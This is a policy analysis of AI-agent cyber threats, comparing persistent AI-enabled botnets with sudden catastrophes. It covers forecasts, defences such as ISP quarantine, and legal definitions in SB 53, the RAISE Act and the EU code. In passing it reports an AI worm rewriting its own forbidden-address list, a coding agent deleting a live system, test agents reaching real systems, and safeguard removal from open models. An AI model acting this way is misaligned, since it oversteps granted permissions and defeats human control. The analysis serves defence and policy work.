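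Forecasters also disagree strongly, which is not visible in the medians. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project involving 22 people with opposing views on AI, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts from the institute's regular panel came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

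Odds that prominent people give in interviews or essays are weaker evidence than any of these surveys, because the speaker chooses which event to talk about and when, and often leaves the deadline vague. Amodei's botnet warning included a date and a cost but no probability. Murphy and colleagues report that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about superintelligence. Forecasters have underestimated AI so far, so that gap doesn't show that the company leaders are wrong.

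### The break-even probability

Suppose persistent harm costs *L* a year, and a catastrophe would cost *C* and has a yearly probability *p*. The expected cost of the catastrophe is *pC* a year, so it is larger than the cost of the persistent harm when

*p* > *L*/*C*

If *L* is $20 billion, roughly the FBI's total for 2025, the break-even probability is 20% a year for a $100 billion catastrophe and 2% a year for a $1 trillion one. These probabilities depend heavily on which losses count as persistent harm.

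| Yearly persistent loss (*L*) | Break-even for $100 billion | Break-even for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion: losses in 2025 complaints to the FBI that involved AI | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| $20 billion: roughly all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 | 20% | 2% |
| $70 billion: the median expert's forecast for 2031 if AI progress is rapid | 70% | 7% |
| $148 billion: the Consumer Federation of America's estimate for 2025 | Never | 15% |

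In a comparison of AI threats, *L* should be the loss that AI adds. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The difference, $24 billion a year, can serve as an estimate of the added loss and is close to the $20 billion in the example. It is too high for autonomous agents, because much of it would come from human criminals who use AI to write more convincing messages.

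Smaller increases can matter too. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* raises the question of whether developers should act once AI seems to have increased cybercrime by 10%. Based on the FBI's figure, a 10% increase would be about $2 billion a year, twice the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe in California law.

The surveys suggest that, counting money alone, persistent harm has a higher expected cost than catastrophe when *L* is $20 billion. MIT's highest figure, 21.5% over five years, is about 4.7% a year, well below the 20% a $100 billion catastrophe would need to match it, and it covers far more than rogue agents. For larger losses, Halstead and Righetti's respondents put the chance of worms doing $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage in 2026 at about 0.1% without further AI progress. Even if AI tripled that chance, it would be far below the 2% break-even.

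The comparison is less clear for the damage that AI adds. Halstead and Righetti's model gives an extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year from worms, less than the $24 billion from cybercrime. When asked directly, superforecasters estimated about $23 billion, roughly the same as cybercrime, and experts estimated about $52 billion, more than twice as much. The worm figures are worldwide while the FBI's are mostly American, so persistent harm would be larger relative to worms in a worldwide comparison.

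### When the catastrophe kills people

Counting deaths changes the ranking quickly. If a government counts each death as a loss of $10 million, a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people costs $1 trillion, and the break-even probability is again 2% a year. It falls to 0.2% for a million deaths and to 1 in 400,000 for 800 million deaths, which would cost $8 quadrillion.

The panel's median estimate for slow progress is a 0.08% chance by 2030. That is about 1 in 5,600 a year, or 70 times the break-even probability. The panel's estimate for rapid progress is about 900 times the break-even probability. Both estimates would still exceed the break-even probability if each death were counted as only $1 million.

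However, those estimates cover every way AI might kill 800 million people, including engineered diseases and wars. If only one such catastrophe in a hundred came from agents spreading beyond human control, the slow-progress figure would fall to about 0.7 times the break-even, so persistent harm would cost slightly more than catastrophe. The rapid-progress figure would still be nine times the break-even, so catastrophe would cost more. Survey questions about specific routes to mass death would therefore be more useful here than questions about AI in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters about one route, human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if AI models passed certain tests.

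Even the sceptical group's estimate would give extinction a higher expected cost than $20 billion a year in fraud. At $10 million per death, the deaths of all 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so the expected cost would match the fraud at a probability of 1 in 4 million a year. The sceptical group's estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about 1 in 60,000 a year, more than 60 times as high. The other group's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe was about 170 times the sceptics'.

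Some philosophers would also count everyone who would have been born later. *C* then has no obvious limit, so extinction ranks first at almost any probability above zero. The ranking then no longer depends on evidence about AI, which many people take as a reason to distrust the method.

### Why past averages can mislead

The cost comparison above may still understate catastrophe, because the damage from worms is probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total. Halstead and Righetti expect this because worms spread exponentially. Their estimates fit the pattern, since NotPetya accounts for about $10 billion of the $11 billion that the two worms of 2017 cost.

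The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss that counts is *m*, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more huge losses. The average loss is α*m*/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The table uses *m* = $1 billion.

| α | Average loss | Chance of more than $10 billion | Chance of more than $100 billion | Share of expected loss from events above $100 billion |
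|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 billion | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1.5 | $3 billion | 3.2% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | 7.9% | 0.6% | 63% |

Suppose α is really 1.1 and the world has seen 20 major worms. The chance that none of them did more than $100 billion of damage is 88%. When none did, the average recorded loss is about $4 billion, so a careful analyst would underestimate the true average of $11 billion by almost two thirds.

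The real record contains only two worms, too few to estimate α. The chance that at least one of two worms would cost more than $10 billion is 2% if α is 2 and 15% if α is 1.1, so NotPetya is weak evidence for a heavy tail.

Heavy tails also weaken one of Halstead and Righetti's conclusions. They reject their respondents' estimates of $10 billion to $15 billion a year because damage from worms since 2009 has averaged about $1 billion or less, and small worms can't make up the difference. But a short record is likely to have missed the largest events. The respondents' 0.1% chance of damage in the trillions would alone add about $3 billion a year if such damage averaged $3 trillion. The respondents' estimates may still be too high.

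Unlike a Pareto distribution, real losses have an upper limit. Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper bound on losses from a worm today. If every larger loss in the α = 1.1 example counted as $150 billion, the average would drop from $11 billion to about $5 billion. More than half of the expected loss therefore depends on their estimate of the worst case, which nobody has observed.

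Fraud totals are much steadier because they add up about a million complaints, so no single victim can change them much. The main uncertainty is how fast they will grow. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a total of $70 billion in 2031 and sees a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

### Objections to ranking by expected cost

Halstead and Righetti accept much of the common objection that probabilities like these are invented. They say that single numbers can convey more confidence than the evidence supports, and that readers tend to give numbers too much weight. But they argue that unaided intuition, the alternative, is also biased and is harder to check. Numbers also make it easier to see where two people disagree. The gap between 4% and 90% for criminal gangs, for example, is a reason to study gangs' motives before their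 skills.

The objection is less serious in some cases because the break-even calculation doesn't need an exact probability. Someone who puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack anywhere between 0.1% and 10% can still conclude that its expected yearly cost is less than the $20 billion a year lost to fraud. This doesn't work for mass death, where the break-even probability is 1 in 400,000. No forecaster has a track record showing that they can tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from a risk of 1 in a million, so a realistic range would include probabilities above and below the break-even.

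Another objection is that expected cost ignores irreversibility. A 2% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected cost as losing $20 billion every year, but people can learn from yearly losses and improve their defences. The objection is fairly weak for purely financial losses that are spread widely, because $1 trillion is only about 1% of what the world produces in a year. It is stronger if the loss falls on one small country, and strongest for extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

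One way to take irreversibility seriously is to limit the probability of catastrophe first and compare costs afterwards. MIT argues along these lines that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk management frameworks, regardless of other demands on funding. This approach avoids putting a price on extinction, but it still needs a believable probability. It depends even more on the definition of catastrophe, because under MIT's definition five years of ordinary fraud could exceed the limit.

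Even a correct ranking of harms would not show where spending would prevent the most harm. Suppose a $1 billion programme could cut $20 billion of yearly fraud by 10%, saving $2 billion a year. To save as much in expected cost, the same money would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. That is twice the entire 0.1% chance that Halstead and Righetti's respondents gave for worms.

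## Which defences each threat model puts first

Defences against yearly fraud and a $1 trillion disaster need to act at different times. Defenders can learn from each round of a recurring botnet, so faster clean-up reduces harm year after year. Clean-up helps much less with a disaster that is over in a day, so the money has to go towards preventing it or limiting what it can destroy. Some measures help against both threats, but researchers have properly tested very few of them.

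### Devices and company networks

Many cheap devices ship with the same password, so malware can get in by trying a short list of common ones. Britain has banned easily guessable default passwords, and Anthropic's researchers cite the ban as a possible solution, according to Engadget.

There is a little laboratory evidence that basic protection helps. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) infected seven devices with Mirai, restarted them to clear it, and reconnected them to the internet. Mirai reinfected six of them, after an average of 2 to 47 minutes depending on the device. The seventh, a camera that refused all logins for half an hour after a wrong password, stayed clean for 48 hours.

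However, Mirai moves quickly from device to device. An AI agent that needs a day or more to set up each device would lose little by waiting half an hour, so stopping it would take a password it couldn't guess. Better passwords mainly defend against persistent botnets. Someone worried about catastrophe would care about secure televisions only if agents could use them to reach data centres, which nobody has shown.

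Segmentation means dividing a network so that a break-in on one machine doesn't give access to the rest. To defend against AI worms, the Toronto team recommends segmentation and running automated attacks on one's own network to find the weak points first, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*. The worm's individual attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded 44% of the time, and at that rate at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 82% of the time. A barrier that only makes each attempt harder therefore doesn't hold for long, whereas segmentation keeps the worm from reaching other machines to attack them.

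Sudden disasters are the best reason to pay for segmentation and offline backups. When NotPetya hit Maersk, the company had a usable backup only by luck.

### The Dutch quarantine trial

The best evidence on any of these defences comes from a trial of what internet providers can do about customers with infected devices. Çetin and colleagues traced 96 million addresses that had shown signs of Mirai and found that over 87% belonged to consumer broadband providers, which can identify their customers and restrict their connections. One such provider, with several million customers, took part in the trial. It is in the Netherlands, according to *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022).

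From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned customers newly reported as infected with Mirai to three groups. The provider put 40 in quarantine, emailed 40 and told the other 43 nothing for 14 days. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 websites, including those for banking, webmail and Microsoft updates. Any other address led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done about the infection.

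| Group | Customers | Clean after 5 days | Clean after 14 days | Median infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 88% | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email | 40 | 55% | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 60% | 74% | 66 hours |

Çetin and colleagues counted customers as clean only if they showed no sign of Mirai for another 21 days. Email made no detectable difference. Only half of the 16 emailed customers who later gave interviews remembered the message. If quarantine did nothing, a difference as large as the one observed between quarantine and no notice would arise by chance less than 4% of the time, which is fairly good evidence for such small groups.

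The growth model depends on the average length of an infection, which a few long infections raise much more than they raise the median. Joining the table's figures with straight lines gives an average of about six days without notice and three with quarantine, counting only the 14 days of the trial. A population that doubles every three days shrinks if infections last less than 4.3 days on average, so quarantine could turn growth into decline. The margin is small, though. If the last 8% of quarantined customers went on spreading the infection for 17 more days, the average would return to about 4.3 days.

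Detection is a bigger problem. The provider relied on one monitoring group's daily reports, which listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own sensors saw. If quarantine reached one infected customer in ten, the average would fall only from 6 days to 5.7. Spending on finding infections would therefore probably achieve more than spending on better notices.

The results may also overstate how well these defences would work against something other than Mirai. Mirai disappears when a device restarts, which probably explains many of the recoveries in the group that received no notice. In the provider's business network, where owners seem to leave devices on, only 58% were clean after 14 days and the median infection lasted 198 hours. An agent that survived restarts would probably last at least as long. Quarantine would still stop it from spreading, because the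 restriction works whether or not anyone cleans the device.

Only 5 of 97 customers quarantined before the trial showed signs of Mirai again within five months, although the laboratory devices were reinfected within the hour. About 40% of customers in quarantine mentioned unplugging the device, but devices in the group that received no notice also stayed clean. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for the low reinfection rate.

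Providers have little reason to offer quarantine widely. About half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk, and between 10% and 19% said they couldn't work. The provider pays for those calls and risks losing the customers, while most of the benefit goes to the people the botnet would have attacked. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* reaches the same conclusion from earlier clean-up programmes in Japan. Repeat cases add to the cost. In another study, Çetin, Altena and colleagues counted 1,736 quarantines among 1,208 customers.

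Quarantine would do almost nothing against a fast worm, which would reach most of its targets before the provider's next daily report arrived.

### Takedowns, with and without a server

Once police have seized a botnet's servers and web addresses, usually with a court order, they can redirect infected devices that check for commands to a harmless machine. They sometimes also clean the devices remotely, as they did with Emotet.

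Botnet takedowns need the help of many organisations. Nearly two dozen technology companies assisted in the March 2026 action against Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) adds that the network operator Lumen blocked traffic to control servers. But several newer botnets had already copied Kimwolf's spreading method and were competing for the same devices. Removing one operator leaves the vulnerable devices to the others, so takedowns achieve more when someone also secures the devices.

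Remote cleaning is easier when an operation depends heavily on a few machines. In November 2026, authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized US web addresses that criminals had used with it (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). Officials blame Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) calls the operation a disruption. That word is sensible because Emotet recovered from a similar clean-up within months, so a few quiet weeks would be weak evidence that Gootloader is gone.

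Takedowns mostly serve the persistent threat model, but they can also remove tools that someone might use for a disaster. In August, the Justice Department (2026) and the FBI seized the web addresses of QScan and QTRouter, two platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against critical infrastructure in the United States. Seizing an address makes a tool harder to use but doesn't remove hackers from networks they have already entered, which would matter more if they were preparing for sabotage.

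A botnet without a central server is harder to take down, but it can be done. Sality, a Russia-based botnet whose infected machines passed orders to each other, ran for 23 years before authorities and security companies dismantled it in September 2026 (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). Defenders can join such a network and feed its machines false information about their neighbours until each one is connected only to the defenders. The time a takedown needs presumably also depends on how much priority it gets, so 23 years is a poor estimate for a determined effort.

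This method would only partly work against AI agents, because a copy that runs its own model could keep operating alone. A model split across many cheap devices is more vulnerable because it stops working when enough of them lose contact. Arrests would help only if a person were running the agents.

### Computing power and hosted models

Developers of hosted models already stop some abuse by controlling access. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, sellers of spyware and others. The cases range from a network of fake dating apps for defrauding people to systems for monitoring dissidents. Most of this is the kind of steady harm to many victims that the persistent threat model puts first. The list can't show how much misuse the company missed, and Anthropic says persistent attackers continuously test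 its safeguards.

Monitoring can conflict with privacy, because many businesses don't want an AI provider to keep their data. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that checks automatically for misuse without retaining the data. This is better than leaving those customers unmonitored, but nobody can search old records when someone discovers a new kind of misuse. Anthropic found the earliest of its four test incidents months later, by searching stored transcripts.

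Cloud companies can also check who their customers are before renting out computing power. These checks would be most useful against METR's rogue population, which would need thousands of high-end chips to become very large. They would help less against small operations, because a criminal renting a single processor looks much like a student renting one. Nobody has tested customer checks against AI agents in anything like the Dutch trial, so the case for them is still mostly theoretical.

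The companies with the most useful information often aren't looking for rogue agents. Bollinger and colleagues recommend that cloud companies and AI providers start sharing data with independent monitors soon, before more agents move from cloud services to local machines. They note that strange bills or purchases of computing power could reveal an agent that nobody has noticed in the network traffic.

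Neither kind of control covers open-weight models. Their developers have no user accounts to close, and the Toronto worm avoided customer checks by running its model on hijacked processors. Built-in refusals are a poor substitute. EquiStamp and the non-profit FAR.AI found that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works", Chris Canal told Engadget.

The Toronto researchers say on CleverHans that they wanted to know whether small, free models were too weak to pose a threat, as the policy debate had assumed. Their worm suggests that controls on the strongest hosted models would miss much of the persistent threat. Those controls make more sense against catastrophe, if the worst attacks need the best models. Even then, they only delay the problem until an open-weight model catches up.

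### What developers can do before release

Isolating a test environment means preventing agents inside it from reaching the internet. The lack of isolation at Anthropic came from a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Preventing a mistake like that takes few resources compared with almost anything else developers do for safety.

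Whether an agent can change its own limits makes a large difference. Help Net Security reports that the Toronto worm found a list of forbidden addresses in its own code and rewrote the list without being asked. The researchers had also put the worm on an isolated network, which kept it from reaching anyone else's machines. Instructions to an agent, or settings it can edit, don't really isolate it.

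*Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company has since introduced new security rules and changed its training. Outside review seems worth adding, because Anthropic was assembling records to share with METR when it found the transcripts its first search had missed.

Alignment work, which tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, matters when nobody has told the agent to do harm. Anthropic's newer models did better in the company's replica of the PyPI incident, though not nearly well enough. Alignment does very little to stop a criminal who downloads a model, strips out its refusals and tells it to spread. Someone who expects mostly criminal botnets would therefore give it low priority, while someone who fears agents escaping on their own might put it first.

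Securing a model's weights against theft is the defence most obviously connected to irreversible harm, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy any more than it can recall an open-weight model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that developers should protect the whole development environment from outsiders and insiders, and test their own defences regularly. Bollinger and colleagues think weight theft is becoming a less central concern, because a model's ability increasingly depends on how much computing it uses while it works. A thief would need that computing power too, which would deter a small gang but probably not a state.

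Developers can also release a model in stages. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable, the version for general use, passed questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, while Mythos had far fewer restrictions. This protection depends on whether users can get around the restrictions.

Developers can also give defenders early access. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* reports that this was Anthropic's reason for first limiting Mythos to selected organisations. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving vetted defenders an unrestricted model four months before anyone can download it, and about keeping the model on the developer's servers with refusals and other safeguards. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that each policy would reduce the risk from data-destroying worms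 compared with immediate open-weight release, but they disagreed widely about how much.

Respondents expected the safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Several doubted that four months would be enough for defenders, and some argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit. If the extra risk after a release lasts at most three months, as Halstead and Righetti guess, four months would cover that period for organisations that update their software promptly. But many don't, as Conficker showed. Early access helps people find and fix flaws, but it doesn't protect organisations that are slow to install the fixes, such as a regional water company that takes another year.

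Restricting a model too broadly can also hinder defenders. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off both models for all customers to comply. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Many signatories probably want to use these tools, so they aren't neutral, but they are also the people who would have to fix the security flaws.

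### One budget and two lists

Suppose a government has $100 million for defence and asks two officials how to divide it. One expects AI agents to bring mostly persistent botnets, and the other thinks the main danger is a single disaster. The amounts in the table, in millions of dollars, are invented.

| Defence | Expects botnets | Expects a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Finding infected devices and quarantining customers | 35 | 5 |
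| Securing or replacing cheap devices | 20 | 5 |
| Takedowns and remote cleaning | 20 | 5 |
| Monitoring hosted models and cloud customers | 15 | 15 |
| Segmentation and offline backups for hospitals and utilities | 10 | 25 |
| Isolating AI tests and checking them from outside | 0 | 15 |
| Securing model weights | 0 | 20 |
| Early access for defenders | 0 | 10 |

The first official's largest item, $35 million, isn't extravagant. If each of Kimwolf's two million devices belonged to a different household, half of the quarantined customers called their provider, and each call cost $20, the calls would cost $20 million, leaving $15 million for finding the devices.

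The officials could spend $40 million, the sum of the smaller figure in each row, without settling their disagreement. Monitoring and protection for hospitals and utilities make up $25 million of that. A hospital with offline backups recovers faster from both an ordinary ransomware attack and a worm like NotPetya.

An undecided government could choose how to spend the remaining $60 million by asking which defences would still be possible later. Providers can start quarantining customers after a botnet appears, although they would do it badly without preparation, but nobody can secure a model's weights after a thief has copied them. This favours the second official's list, at least for a model that would be dangerous if stolen.

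But the government needn't pay for everything on that list. Developers can afford to secure their own weights and isolate their own tests, which would free $35 million of the second official's budget. Internet providers have much weaker reasons to pay for quarantine. Public money might therefore achieve more if spent on quarantine, even in the view of someone who worries mostly about disaster.

### How far ordinary security goes

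Michael Bailey told Engadget that the right response to AI worms looks like "what we've been doing in systems security for a very long time". Bailey's list is patching, isolation, good passwords and good habits. The same approach is relevant to other parts of the table, since isolating AI tests and protecting model weights also apply old ideas to new things.

The experiments support Bailey's view of worms that criminals release. Patching, passwords and better configuration would have closed the openings that the Toronto worm and GLM-5.2 used. Neither result suggests that defenders need a new kind of security, though they may need to apply existing measures much faster.

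Agents that people have deliberately given access are harder to defend against. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. A password would not have prevented this, because the agent already had access. The ordinary security defence is to give an agent only the permissions it needs. But Bollinger and colleagues found that people check agents less carefully as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Alignment work therefore has to address the risks that permission limits leave.

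Cleaning up afterwards cannot undo deaths, restore wiped records that have no backup, or reverse the theft of weights, so people who fear a catastrophe may object to relying on it. Zhengxiong Li thinks an AI system that spreads without a central service might be difficult to contain, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The objection is weaker for a slow replicator on household devices, where late removal would still prevent later harm, as it presumably did with Sality.

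It counts against relying on quarantine and takedowns, but not really against Bailey, whose measures mostly work before a break-in. Relying on prevention has a similar problem, since defenders who stop each attempt 90% of the time have only a 12% chance of stopping 20 in a row. If one successful attempt could do irreversible harm, they also have to limit what it can destroy.

Offline backups do this for hospital records, and manual controls can do it for a water company. For military satellites, doing this would require separating ordinary from nuclear command traffic, so that an agent's mistake in a conventional conflict doesn't look like the start of a nuclear strike.

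## How laws and company policies build in a threat model

Governments and AI companies also have to choose between the two threat models, and they usually do so when they define "catastrophic" or "severe" harm in a law or policy. The definition determines which harms a developer has to test for, plan for and report. Causing other harms may still be illegal, but the developer has no special duty to look for them in advance.

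### "A single incident" in California and New York

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, covers companies that train frontier models, which are models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

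The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. All the damage must arise from "a single incident", a phrase the Legislature did not define.

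A July 2025 draft of the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). By September, legislators had removed "scheme" and "course of conduct" and lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, so the final law covers smaller disasters but probably fewer long-running operations. In its September analysis, the committee wrote that legislators narrowed the bill in response to opponents' concerns, and it listed the change to this phrase under a general heading about refining definitions.

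There is a good reason to limit the definition. Losses reported in AI-related complaints to the FBI already came to $893 million in 2025. If a law added up losses from unrelated crimes, ordinary misuse of any popular model might soon pass $1 billion, and "catastrophic" would mean very little. But "scheme, or course of conduct" would have combined only thefts that belonged to one operation, so legislators could have kept those words and still excluded unrelated frauds.

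New York's legislators rewrote the state's RAISE Act in 2026, adopting California's definition almost word for word, including its reference to a single incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists an effective date of 1 January 2027.

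### A botnet that takes $1,500 from each of a million people

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent running on a frontier model operates a botnet that steals $1,500 from each of a million people over a year. The total of $1.5 billion is well above the threshold in SB 53, and the law's list of covered conduct includes theft without human oversight. Whether the harm is catastrophic under SB 53 therefore depends on whether a year of theft counts as one incident.

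A lawyer for the state could argue that the incident was the agent's escape or release, and that all of the million thefts arose from it. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, paraphrases the test as damage "in a single incident", but the actual words, "arising from a single incident", leave a little more room for harm that builds up afterwards.

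The developer's lawyer would point out that the July draft had wording that plainly covered a year-long scheme, and that legislators removed it. Courts often treat such deletions as deliberate, so the developer would probably win. The botnet takes about $4 million a day and would need 244 days to pass $1 billion. If it emptied the same accounts in one night, the loss would almost certainly count as catastrophic.

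The botnet probably isn't a reportable incident either. Developers have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, which raises the same question again, and they have to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July draft also required them to report loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Another category might apply if the agent escaped by deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

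If a criminal supervised the botnet in this example, the thefts would no longer lack human oversight. An AI-assisted version of 911 S5, whose customers stole an estimated $5.9 billion, could therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk regardless of the losses. SB 53 doesn't apply at all if the botnet runs on a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and models small enough to run on household devices are very likely below that threshold. Legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

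The definition may also leave out part of the harm from a sudden disaster. Most of the cost of NotPetya, the worst worm on record, came from work that never got done, and it isn't obvious that lost sales count as "damage to, or loss of, property", even though the law includes intangible property. If only a tenth of NotPetya's roughly $10 billion cost counted, it would not pass the threshold.

The committee also proposed in July that developers disclose whether they could still shut a model down in a critical incident. The transparency requirements in the final law don't include that duty. The information might not matter much in a sudden attack, but in an operation that lasts a year it's one of the most useful things a government could know.

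### The European code of practice

Developers can use the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code uses the term "risk modelling" for working out how a harm might come about, because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Signatories must assess four risks for every covered model. Two of these are loss of control, which lists self-replication among its possible causes, and cyber offence, which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The code sets no threshold in money or deaths for either risk.

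Both threat models fit the code's description of a systemic risk. The characteristics that count include speed, as with a fast worm, and damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse, as with a replicator that nobody can remove. The example botnet would probably count as a cyber offence risk, and also as a loss of control risk if nobody could shut the model down.

The deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the kind of harm:

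- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

A developer would probably have five days to report the botnet after learning that its model was involved. It would then have to update the report at least every four weeks, or about 13 times a year, until the incident was resolved. Regular updates suit a persistent operation much better than a single report does.

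But developers have a lot of discretion. *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A developer might decide that a $1,500 theft isn't serious, or that it can't tell whether a million thefts are connected. If the botnet runs on an open-weight model, the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

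| Text | Would the botnet be a catastrophic or systemic risk? | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Yes, as a scheme or course of conduct | Yes, within 15 days |
| SB 53 as enacted | Probably not | Probably not |
| RAISE Act as amended | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | Probably | Probably, within 5 days |

### Laws about devices

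Two other laws deal with persistent harm without mentioning AI agents. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, or PSTI Act, has applied to makers, importers and sellers of connected consumer devices since 29 April 2024. Each device must come with its own password or let the user set one. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide updates, but the Act sets no minimum period.

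The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers almost all hardware and software that connects to a network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to design products securely, sell none with known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

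Under both laws, the duty depends on the product, not the size of the loss. If the example botnet spread through a flaw in a television box, the maker would have to report the flaw even if the botnet had stolen nothing yet. Regulators therefore don't have to add up losses or decide whether a year of theft is one incident.

The main weakness is old devices. The British rules cover only products sold since they took effect, and most of the European duties won't apply to products already on the market in December 2027 unless their makers substantially change them. Off-brand boxes often come from companies that a regulator can't reach, so both laws also put duties on importers. Neither law addresses agents that log in with stolen passwords, and researchers have only partly tested whether better device security would stop an AI agent.

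### How replication lost its place in company frameworks

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company policies served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The largest developers once set a separate danger threshold for autonomous replication, but they no longer do.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model showed early signs that it could replicate on its own. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this replication threshold with a checkpoint for general autonomy, based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint required more testing but did not automatically require stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) lists the later revisions, including a complete rewrite in February 2026.

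The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but not replication. The closest is the threshold for misaligned AI, which concerns sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A self-replicating AI that persisted on household devices for years would reach that threshold only if it also committed such sabotage.

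Anthropic explains the February rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be less safe. The company therefore separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The obvious objection is that a company in a race can always say its competitors haven't agreed. Anthropic answers that it has made some commitments conditional on competitors doing the same. It also says it remains free to pause on its own, but any company can do that with or without a policy.

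OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked model autonomy as one of four risk categories and placed the ability to survive and replicate without help at the most dangerous level. In April 2025, OpenAI cut the tracked categories to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication became a "research category", which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as an area that could cause severe harm but doesn't yet meet the criteria for tracking.

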